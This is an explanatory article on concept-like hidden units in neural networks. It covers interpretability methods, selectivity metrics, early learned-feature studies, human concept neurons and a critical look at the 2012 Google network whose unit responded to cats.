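# Concept-like units in deep neural networks: the 2012 cat detector, character-level recurrent networks and what they show

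## Units, features and what it means for a unit to respond to a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected calculating elements called units, or neurons, after the brain cells that inspired the design. People who examine trained networks sometimes find a concept-like unit, which is one whose output follows a category or property that people can name but that no one assigned to it. The best-known examples are a unit that responded to cats, in a network that Google researchers trained in 2012, and a unit that stayed on between quotation marks, in a text-predicting network that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described in 2015. Whether a name like "cat detector" fits such a unit depends a good deal on how one measures its response.

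### From weighted sums to trained networks

A single unit does very little. It receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The unit's output is called its activation. The most popular choice of f, according to the review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and no bias. Inputs of 4 and 1 give a total of 5, so the activation is 5. Swapping the inputs gives a total of −10, so the activation is 0. If the inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring patches of a picture, this unit is a crude edge detector, because it responds to a bright patch on the left of a dark one but not to the reverse or to two equally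 bright patches.

Units are arranged in layers. The bottom layer takes in the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer beneath it. The activations of the top layer are the network's output. The units in between are called hidden units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether in one unit or across many. LeCun and colleagues describe a typical progression of features in image networks, from edges to small arrangements of edges, then to parts of familiar objects, and finally to whole objects.

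The weights do all the work here, and nobody sets them by hand. They start as small random numbers. During training the network processes an example, and a formula compares its output with the desired output and gives the error as a single number E. The training program then calculates, for every weight w, how much E would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

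change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small step size. The method for getting all these slopes efficiently, by working backwards from the output layer, is back-propagation. Then come the next few examples, and the next, until the average error stops falling. A typical network of 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights.

When a network is trained with labels, people supply the desired output by marking each photograph "house", "car" or "cat", and the error measures how far the network's scores are from that label. In training without labels, the desired output comes from the data. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code, so the target for a photograph is the photograph itself. A network that predicts the next character might be given "the ca" and assign a probability to each possible next letter. The lower the probability it gave to the letter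 that does come next, the larger its error. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) points out that a label chosen from N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand categories. Images, sound and video carry far more.

A hidden unit comes to respond to a concept "without being programmed to" in the sense that people choose the data, the architecture (how many units, in what layers, with what connections) and the objective (the error to lower), but not what the unit stands for. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify. The task specifies the correct states of only the input and output units, so the learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active. The paper contrasts this with the perceptron, an earlier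 kind of network in which a person fixed the input connections of the intermediate "feature analysers".

An output unit for "cat" in a network trained on labelled photographs is not a discovery, because the network's makers assigned it to cats. A hidden unit that responds to cats in the same network is more interesting, though training on the labels still favoured anything that helped to tell cats apart. Training without labels removes that pressure, but the choice of data still matters, because a hidden unit that responds to cats can help an autoencoder only if there are cats in the pictures.

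### Local codes, distributed codes and the grandmother cell

Nothing in this procedure favours units that respond to concepts people can name. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network might store things. In a local code, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. With eight units that are each either on or off, a local code can represent eight animals, while a distributed code has 256 possible patterns to use.

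Besides increasing capacity, a distributed code helps a network generalize. Suppose a network with such a code learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections of the units in the chimpanzee pattern, and since the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. A network with one unit per animal would need some extra mechanism to apply what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas. The disadvantage of a distributed code is interference. If chimpanzee and onion are both patterns over the same units, the network can hardly represent both at once, so Hinton and colleagues proposed separate groups of units for separate roles. They also conceded that a local code makes it easier for the person who built the network to know what its parts represent. This is a reason for some suspicion when investigators find local codes, because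 those are the codes they can read. A feature represented by a pattern over a thousand units may not be noticeable in any one of them.

Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines it as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as one's grandmother. The term comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in any pose or medium, and destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy can still conceive of a mother in general but no longer of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

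The idea of a "grandmother cell" never became precise. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers shifted between a cell for *my* grandmother and a cell for *any* grandmother, and concludes that neuroscience has mostly forgotten the hypothesis without disproving it. Recordings have found neurons that come close to the idea but don't fully fit it. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron", found in recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, responded to various pictures of the actress. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow by herself. Christof Koch, one of the researchers behind these recordings, told Scientific American that the team was not calling such neurons grandmother cells.

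Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give a definition for artificial networks that is strict enough to test in their study of image-labelling networks, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They count a unit as local for a category only if every member of the category activates it more than any non-member does.

### Three questions to ask of a candidate unit

"This unit detects cats" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others. It helps to ask:

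1. Does the unit respond to the category, and to little else?
2. Does the network use the unit?
3. Does the unit respond to the category itself, or to something that goes with it?

A unit could pass the test of selectivity but fail the test of use, if its activation tracks cats reliably but the rest of the network does the same job without it. It could also pass both tests and still not represent cats. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit activated by a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The Kudrow picture raises a similar doubt, because a neuron that tracks Aniston may be tracking the television series she was in.

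### The tools

The oldest and easiest method is to look at top-activating examples. The investigator runs a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sorts them by the activation of one unit and inspects the top of the list, commonly the top nine images. This is useful for forming a hypothesis about the unit but not for confirming it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may show only one of several kinds of thing that the unit responds to. The list also leaves out everything ranked lower, including images of cats that did not activate the unit. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi consider the method subjective and hard to extend to a whole network because a person has to judge how to label each unit.

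Activation maximisation does away with the collection and searches for the input x that drives the unit hardest:

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation. The procedure is training turned around. The weights stay frozen, and the program changes the input instead, starting from a random image and nudging each pixel in whatever direction raises the activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the method with separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, since a branch that did nothing for the unit would have no reason to appear. In practice the raw result is often unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" output and looks to a person like noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximise a(x) − R(x), or to search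 only among pictures that a second, image-generating network can produce. Both help a great deal. They also mean that some of what looks natural in the final picture comes from the penalty or the generator, so a handsome portrait of a cat is weaker evidence than it appears. Nor is the winning image necessarily exclusive: one made for the hartebeest unit is likely to excite the impala unit as well. Text poses a further obstacle, because characters come in discrete steps and nobody can nudge a "b" slightly towards a "c".

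Neither tool tests whether the network uses the unit. Ablation tests this by fixing the unit's output, usually at zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do. If the network then mislabels cats but still gets everything else right, the unit mattered for cats. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have duplicate units. Gross makes a similar point about brains, where several grandmother cells might respond to the same grandmother, so the loss of one or two would go unnoticed. Researchers can remove units in groups instead, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all, and Sajjad and colleagues describe the existing shortcuts as approximations that can miss the right group.

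Threshold tests measure selectivity, and they need labelled examples even when the network's training did not. The investigator picks an activation level and treats any activation above it as a detection. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of the category's members that are above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-members above it. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that belong to the category. Accuracy is the share of all inputs classified correctly, with members above the threshold and non-members below it.

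### A worked example with 100 cats

The table gives an invented unit's scores at three thresholds on an invented collection of 1,000 images, 100 of which show cats. For comparison, the top row shows a "detector" that outputs "no" for every image.

| Threshold | Cats above it (of 100) | Others above it (of 900) | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
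| High | 20 | 1 | 91.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| Middle | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 60% | 5% | 57.1% |
| Low | 95 | 400 | 59.5% | 95% | 44.4% | 19.2% |

The detector that labels every image "not a cat" is right about all 900 other images, so its accuracy is 90% even though it finds no cats. At the middle threshold, the unit finds 60 cats and correctly rejects 855 other images, which gives an accuracy of 91.5%, only 1.5 points higher. An accuracy figure means little unless we know what giving the same answer for every image would score.

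High precision can also make a unit look more reliable than it is. At the high threshold, 20 of the 21 images above the line are cats, so anyone who looked only at those 21 would call this a cat unit, although it misses four out of five cats. Gale and colleagues describe a real example, a hidden unit in AlexNet, a well-known image-labelling network. Of the 60 images that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the collection held 1,241 monarchs, so the hit rate at that threshold was about 5%.

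Precision is even lower when the concept is rare. The middle threshold's rates, 60% and 5%, look respectable when one image in ten shows a cat. Gale and colleagues' collection had 721,536 images, so monarchs made up fewer than two in a thousand. At the same two rates, a unit would detect about 745 monarchs and raise about 36,000 false alarms. Precision would drop to 2% because images without a monarch far outnumber those with one.

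Some researchers compare average activations instead of using a threshold. One index is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation for the category and μ₂ is its mean for everything else. If the unit averages 10 for cat images and 0.5 for the rest, the index is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. But the index would be the same if half the cat images drove the unit to 20 and the other half left it at zero.

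A common compromise is the F1 score, 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate), which is high only when both precision and hit rate are high. The invented unit gets 0.33, 0.59 and 0.32 at its high, middle and low thresholds, and the detector that always outputs "no" gets zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested a range of such measures with two sanity checks, one with some of the concept's labels missing and one with extra labels added. Accuracy did poorly on both, because its value comes mostly from the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor show the concept. Precision and hit rate each failed one check, and F1 passed both. But F1 still only compares the unit with the labels, so a perfect sofa detector would get a perfect score for cats if every cat in the collection were lying on a sofa and no other picture had a sofa in it.

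## Learned features before 2012, from family trees to edge detectors

Hidden units that people can interpret are about as old as back-propagation. Rumelhart and colleagues illustrated the method with a small network that learned family relationships, and *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) described the same network in more detail.

### Two families in six units

The network learned about two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The family trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to pick out everyone who fitted, in this case Margaret and Jennifer. There were 104 such facts, using twelve relationship words.

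Each person had a separate input unit, so any two people were equally different in the input, and nothing marked Colin as English or young. The 24 person inputs fed into a hidden layer of only six units, so the network had to use a distributed code for people.

After training the network for 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the weights leading into the six units. The weight from Colin's input to a hidden unit directly shows how that unit responds to Colin, and with only 24 people, Hinton could check them all. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2's activation varied with generation and was intermediate for the middle one. Unit 6's activation varied with the branch of the family.

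These features are useful because they let the network store a rule instead of many separate facts. In these conventional families, husbands and wives belong to the same generation. A network with a unit for generation can therefore narrow down the answer to any question about who someone's husband is, including one that was not in its training data. Nobody has relatives in the other tree, so the nationality of the first person also determines the nationality of the answer.

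None of the six units encoded sex, which Hinton at first found surprising. The task probably made it redundant, since "aunt" already implies that the answer is a woman, whoever's aunt she is. In the separate group of six units that encoded relationships, one unit only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a word like "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex as well. The network learned the features that helped it answer its particular questions, so it could leave out an obvious property of the people.

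Hinton did not ablate these units to check whether the network used them, but the training procedure provides indirect evidence that it did. Training shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. Hinton trained the network twice from different starting weights and tested it on only four facts, all left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Memorised pairings could not have produced these correct answers, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer during training.

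The unit name "English" means only "belongs to the first tree", since the network had no other information about English people. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether a network understands a word like "old", Hinton suggested only listing the people for whom the unit is active.

### Words and word classes from prediction

Hinton's network learned from facts that a person had already sorted into people and relationships. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, instead trained networks to predict the next symbol in a plain stream. After each step, the network copied its hidden activations into "context units", which fed back into the hidden layer at the next step. The hidden layer therefore received both the current symbol and a trace of earlier ones.

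In one experiment, Elman trained the network on a stream of 4,963 letters, made by running 200 sentences together without spaces. Each letter had an arbitrary five-bit code. After ten passes through the stream, the prediction error was still fairly high, but it jumped at the start of each word and fell as the word went on. The error curve therefore revealed most of the word boundaries. The "y" in "they" was a doubtful case, because "the" is already a word. Elman warned against treating this as a model of how children learn words. It showed only that letter sequences contain information about where words begin and that a simple network can extract it. Elman inferred this from the network's errors and did not identify a "word boundary" unit.

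A second experiment used whole words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. Each word had its own input unit, so the input contained no hint that "cat" was more like "mouse" than like "smash". After six passes, the network's error in predicting the next word was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network with all its outputs switched off. The error was high because nobody can predict exactly which word comes next in a random sentence. Measured against the true probabilities of the possible next words, it was only 0.053.

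To see how the network did this, Elman recorded the activations of its 150 hidden units each time a word appeared, averaged them for each of the 29 words and grouped the words by the similarity of their averages. The words split into verbs and nouns. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the inanimates included clusters of food and breakable things. Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" appeared in the same position in the grouping as "man" had. The network had not been trained on "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words before it.

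There are two reasons to be careful with the tree of nouns and verbs. Elman's program had built these classes into the sentences, for example by allowing only food to follow "eat" when the eater was human, so the network recovered categories that were already there. Elman also reported a warning from Tony Plate that averaging over contexts could produce such clusters even without learning. In response, Elman clustered all the individual occurrences, and none fell in another word's branch. This was a useful check on the averaging, but comparing the results with those of an untrained network would have answered Plate more directly.

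Elman found the categories by measuring distances between activation patterns across 150 units, and noted that a single unit's activation might be uninterpretable by itself. The network had no access to anything the words referred to. Elman repeated Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

### Why sparse coding produces edges

Photographs are harder than 29 words, and the best-known early result on them concerned much humbler features. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain the behaviour of simple cells. These are neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bar or edge at a particular position, angle and scale. The explanation started by treating a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an amount aᵢ:

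I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The learning procedure looks for patterns that minimise a cost with two parts:

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. One choice for S(x) is log(1 + x²). Suppose σ is 1 and one pattern with an amount of 1 describes a patch as well as two patterns with amounts of 0.71 each. Both options have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is 0.69 for one pattern and 0.81 for two, so the procedure selects the single pattern. It first finds the best amounts for each patch, then adjusts the patterns over many patches to reduce the remaining error.

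Representing each image patch with only a few patterns favours edge-shaped ones, because natural scenes are full of edges. Building an edge takes many separate pixels, or many broad waves that stretch across the whole patch, but a single pattern shaped like a short edge in the right place can represent most of it. Principal components analysis, a standard method, does not find such patterns because it considers only how pixels vary in pairs, which can't capture the way many pixels line up along an edge. Olshausen and Field note that principal components look the same even for images with their phases scrambled, a change that leaves the pairwise statistics intact but destroys the edges.

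They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales. The patterns matched simple cells reasonably well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

As a control, Olshausen and Field ran the same procedure on artificial images. It learned isolated pixels from images built from isolated pixels, and gratings from images built from gratings. The edges therefore came from the photographs rather than the method. An edge is much simpler than a cat, however, and they left open whether similar principles could explain the more complex responses of neurons at later stages of vision.

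### Human neurons that respond to one person

Some neurons further from the eye are far more selective. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They first showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. For each picture that produced a response, they then showed three to eight different views of the same subject.

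The electrodes recorded 993 signals, some from single neurons and some from small groups they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. The researchers measured this selectivity by varying the response threshold and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is about 0.5 for a neuron whose responses don't distinguish the person from anything else, and 1 for a neuron that responds more to every picture of the person than to any other picture. The median area for the 51 was 0.94.

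The Jennifer Aniston neuron scored 1.00 on the 87 pictures in that session, which met the strict standard that Gale and colleagues later applied to artificial units. The score depends on how the category is defined. The neuron did not respond to photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt, and the researchers did not count these as pictures of Aniston.

Other cases suggest that the responses followed identity more than appearance. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. One recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

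Even so, the researchers declined to claim that a single neuron codes for a single thing. Some neurons responded to more than one person, and in half an hour the team could test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient might recognise. They also reasoned that if a neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a person knows, a set of 90 pictures would hardly ever include it. The team found effective pictures quickly, which suggests that each neuron responds to several things.

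Later recordings have added evidence that these neurons respond to the same person in different settings. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, had patients learn and recall pairs of stories that placed the same person, or occasionally the same place, in different contexts. Only one of 33 responsive recordings changed significantly with the story. A decoder using all the recorded activity could identify the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for both. In rodents and monkeys, by contrast, neurons in the hippocampus, part of the same region, tend to change their responses with context.

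Researchers still dispute what the neurons are selective for. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe one that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They attribute such combinations to associations from personal experience. According to them, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead proposed that some of these neurons respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once, used a lenient threshold and found responses too late to reflect visual processing. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 work, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

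Visual appearance cannot explain a neuron's response to a written name. But most selective neurons may not respond to names. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, of which only 86 also responded to the matching name.

### What unlabelled training had achieved by 2011

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* that most earlier methods for training networks without labels had learned only low-level features such as "edge" or "blob" detectors.

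The main exception came from Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. Their network learned one layer at a time, with each layer modelling the patterns of activity in the layer below, and it applied the same detectors at every position in the image. It needed a sparsity term to learn oriented edges. When the network was trained on natural scenes, its first layer learned edges and many units in its second layer responded to contours, corners and surface boundaries, but neither layer learned faces.

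Lee and colleagues kept the first layer and trained two more on up to 100 pictures from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of photographs sorted by object. With face pictures, the second layer learned parts of faces and the third learned larger combinations of them. To measure selectivity, the researchers tested how well individual features in networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars could pick out their own category from the other two. They scored the features by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1. For faces, the average rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

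These scores are high, but the test was easy, since a feature that responds to anything round and skin-coloured would distinguish faces from motorbikes and cars fairly well. More importantly, the face network's upper layers were trained only on faces, so the choice of pictures already supplied the category. Le and colleagues made this objection in 2012, adding that the images were aligned and homogeneous, which amounts to a degree of supervision even without labels. The objection is a little too broad, because Lee and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. Its third layer still became more specific to particular objects, although people had selected those four categories too.

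Le and colleagues suspected that high-level features were missing partly because experiments had been too small. Training took so long that researchers typically shrank their networks and datasets, and often worked with images of just 32 by 32 pixels.

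## The 2012 Google network and its face and cat detectors

Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford University responded by making the images, the collection and the network larger together. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images. Their motivation came partly from neuroscience. If unlabelled images were enough, they reasoned, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together from seeing many of them, without supervision or reward.

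### Ten million frames from YouTube

The researchers built the training set from 10 million YouTube videos, taking only one frame from each to avoid near-duplicates. Each frame was a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, about 39 times as many pixels as in a 32-by-32 image.

The frames had no labels, but people film what interests them, so the frames weren't a neutral sample of the visible world. To see how common faces were, the researchers ran a face detector from the software library OpenCV on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels. It found faces in fewer than 3% of them. The share of whole frames containing a face was probably higher, since each frame has room for nine such patches.

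In the conference version of the paper, Le and colleagues add that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the collection, so they looked for units that responded to bodies and cats. The choice to test for cats was therefore theirs, even though they trained the network without labeling any cats. They did not report what most of its other units responded to.

### One stage, repeated three times

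The network has nine layers, made up of a three-layer stage repeated three times. Each stage filters its input, pools the results and then normalises their contrast.

A filtering unit computes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below. In the first stage the window is 18 by 18 pixels, and with suitable weights the unit responds to an edge at one exact position.

Pooling makes the response less dependent on the edge's exact position. In L2 pooling, each pooling unit takes a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filtering units, squares their outputs, adds the squares and outputs the square root of the total. Suppose a pool contains only two filtering units, with outputs of 3 and 4. The pooling unit outputs √(9 + 16) = 5. If the edge moves slightly and the two outputs change to 5 and 0, the pooled output is still 5, so it still indicates that the edge is present but loses some detail about its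 position.

The third layer, local contrast normalisation, subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding outputs from each output. It then divides the result by a measure of how large the nearby outputs are. As a result, a faint pattern in a low-contrast part of the picture counts about as much as a strong pattern in a high-contrast part.

Lee and colleagues' 2009 network was convolutional, meaning it used the same detectors everywhere in the image. Le and colleagues instead gave every filtering unit its own weights, which they considered more like the brain. Separate weights also let a pool combine quite different patterns, while a pool in a convolutional network combines shifted copies of a single pattern. The network could therefore learn to ignore changes other than shifts in position.

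Separate weights made the network enormous. It had 1 billion of them, when other large networks of the time had around 10 million. (The researchers noted that the human visual cortex is still a million times larger, counting neurons and synapses.)

### What the training rewarded

The network is an autoencoder, but an unusual one, because each stage has to reconstruct its own input. For a stage with input x, training minimises the following cost, summed over all the images:

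‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ contains the weights of the filtering units, so W₁ᵀx is the list of their outputs. W₂ is a second set of weights, which turns those outputs back into a copy of the input. The first term is the squared difference between the copy and the original, and it stops the stage from throwing away information needed to reconstruct the input.

The second term is a sparsity penalty, with one item for each pooling unit j. Hⱼ sums the squared outputs of the filtering units in that pool, with equal weights that stay fixed during training. Apart from ε, a tiny constant, each item is the output of a pooling unit. The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.1.

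Olshausen and Field had penalised each pattern separately. Penalising pools also affects which filters share a pool. If two filtering units both output 1 for the same picture, they add √2, or about 1.41, to the sum when they are in the same pool, but 1 + 1 = 2 when they are in different pools. Training therefore favours arrangements in which filters that tend to be active together share a pool and only a few pools are active for any one picture.

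In the second and third stages, x is the output of the stage below rather than a photograph. The researchers trained all three stages together by minimising the sum of their cost functions. These formulas do not refer to objects. A plausible explanation for the face unit is that a face is a common arrangement of simpler parts, so one active pool for the whole arrangement adds less to the sum than several pools for the parts, much as one edge pattern added less than many pixels. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

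### Sixteen thousand cores, on a thousand computers

The network was too large for one computer, so the researchers divided each copy of it among 169 machines. They ran five copies, which accounts for 845 of the 1,000 machines in the cluster, and trained each on its own portion of the images. At each step, a copy used 100 images to calculate changes to its weights, then sent those changes to a set of servers that held the current weights. The copies did not wait for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. Training took three days.

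Each machine had 16 processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions, so the cluster had 16,000 cores. The press misreported these as 16,000 computers. The best-known report, Markoff's (2012) New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, makes the mistake in its headline, although the text refers to 16,000 processors. Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), correctly refers to CPU cores. The error persists in the title of History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity*.

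### Scoring the units

The face test used 37,000 labelled images. 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection, and the other 23,974 were "distractors" picked at random from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into thousands of categories. The researchers resized the images to fit the part of the picture that a top-layer unit responds to, so the test did not require any unit to detect a small face in a crowded scene.

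For each unit, the researchers found the lowest and highest activation on the test images and placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. The unit's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. They reported the highest-scoring unit in the network.

Le and colleagues repeated the procedure for human bodies and cats, keeping the same proportion of positive images. The cat test had 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 random ImageNet images. The body test used black-and-white images from a single research collection for both the bodies and the backgrounds. The table shows the accuracies they reported.

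| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
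| Best unit, network trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The linear filters were 100,000 random patches from the training images. The researchers used each patch as a template and measured how closely every test image matched it. The best single template reached 74.0% for faces, so a method with no learning achieved more than half of the face unit's lead over "always no". Faces in photographs look rather alike, so a blurry oval with dark patches for eyes matches many of them fairly well. Templates did much worse on cats and bodies. The full network beat the best template by 7 to 9 percentage points in all three tests.

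The paper reports some figures inconsistently, but the differences are small and don't affect the ranking. The text and one table give 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats, while another table gives 76.8% and 74.6%. The best linear filter for cats scores 67.2% in the text and 67.8% in the table.

Choosing both the unit and the threshold on the test images is a more serious flaw, because the best unit may have scored well partly by luck. The researchers should have chosen them on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. Still, luck can't explain much here. With 28,409 images in the cat test, chance variation in one unit's accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers also searched the untrained network in the same way, and its best unit for cats beat always answering "no" by just 1.2 points, compared with 10 for the trained unit. A bigger limitation is that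 a single reported number doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a unit makes.

### What 74.8% means for cats

An accuracy of 74.8% on the 28,409 images in the cat test means about 21,250 right answers and 7,159 wrong ones. Le and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong answers were missed cats and how many were false alarms.

If the hit rate was 50%, the unit missed 5,000 cats, and the remaining 2,159 errors were false alarms among the 18,409 other images, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. About 70% of the test images above the threshold would then have been cats. But more than a third of the test images showed cats. In a collection of 10,000 images where only 1 in 100 shows a cat, the unit would find 50 of the 100 cats and raise about 1,160 false alarms among the other 9,900 images. Only about 4% of the images it flagged would be cats. Its overall accuracy would be about 88%, compared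 with 99% for answering "no" every time.

The table repeats this calculation for other possible hit rates.

| Assumed hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 image in 100 shows a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 12% | 70% | 4% |
| 70% | 23% | 63% | 3% |
| 90% | 33% | 59% | 3% |

All four rows fit the published accuracy. The lowest hit rate that fits is about 28%, with no false alarms, so every image above the threshold would be a cat. But a hit rate of 50% is a reasonable guess. If the unit's activations for cats and for other images followed two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 74.8% at the best threshold would imply a hit rate of about 53% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

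On these numbers, the unit carries considerably more information about cats than any template or first-layer unit, but it would be a poor cat detector in the everyday sense. The face unit did better, though neither unit comes close to meeting Gale and colleagues' strict standard for a local code.

### Did the units respond to faces and cats themselves?

The cat unit became famous for a picture that Le and colleagues made with activation maximisation, a search for the input that activates a unit most strongly. The picture showed a ghostly but recognisable cat's face, and the one for the face unit looked like a human face. The only constraint on the search was a fixed total size for the pixel values. Because the search used no penalty for unnatural images and no image-generating network, the cat's face had to come from the network's own weights. This makes the picture better evidence of what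 the unit responds to than many more polished pictures.

They also looked at the test images that activated each unit most, and showed the top 48 for the face unit. This is weaker evidence, especially because a third of the test images were faces.

Neither method shows how the cat unit would respond to a dog. The distractors were random, so a unit that responded to any furry face with two eyes and pointed ears could have done well. The researchers did not report the unit's response to dogs or human faces. The cats also came from one collection and the distractors from another, so differences in how people had chosen or framed the pictures could have helped the unit. The face test has the same possible problem. The body test avoids it, and the best unit in that test still beat the best template by 8.6 points.

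The researchers also tested whether the face unit still responded when a face changed in size, position or angle. They enlarged, shrank and shifted ten face images and plotted the unit's average response. To test rotation, they used ten sequences of photographs, each showing one person turning by up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the unit was robust to all three kinds of change. This result fits a unit that responds to faces better than one that matches a fixed template. But ten faces is a small sample, an average can hide failures on individual faces, and the researchers reported no such test for the cat unit.

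In the most informative control, the researchers ran the OpenCV face detector over the training set, removed every image in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best unit's score on the face test dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best template's. The face unit therefore depends on faces in the training data, not just on the architecture, in the same way that Olshausen and Field's procedure depended on photographs with edges.

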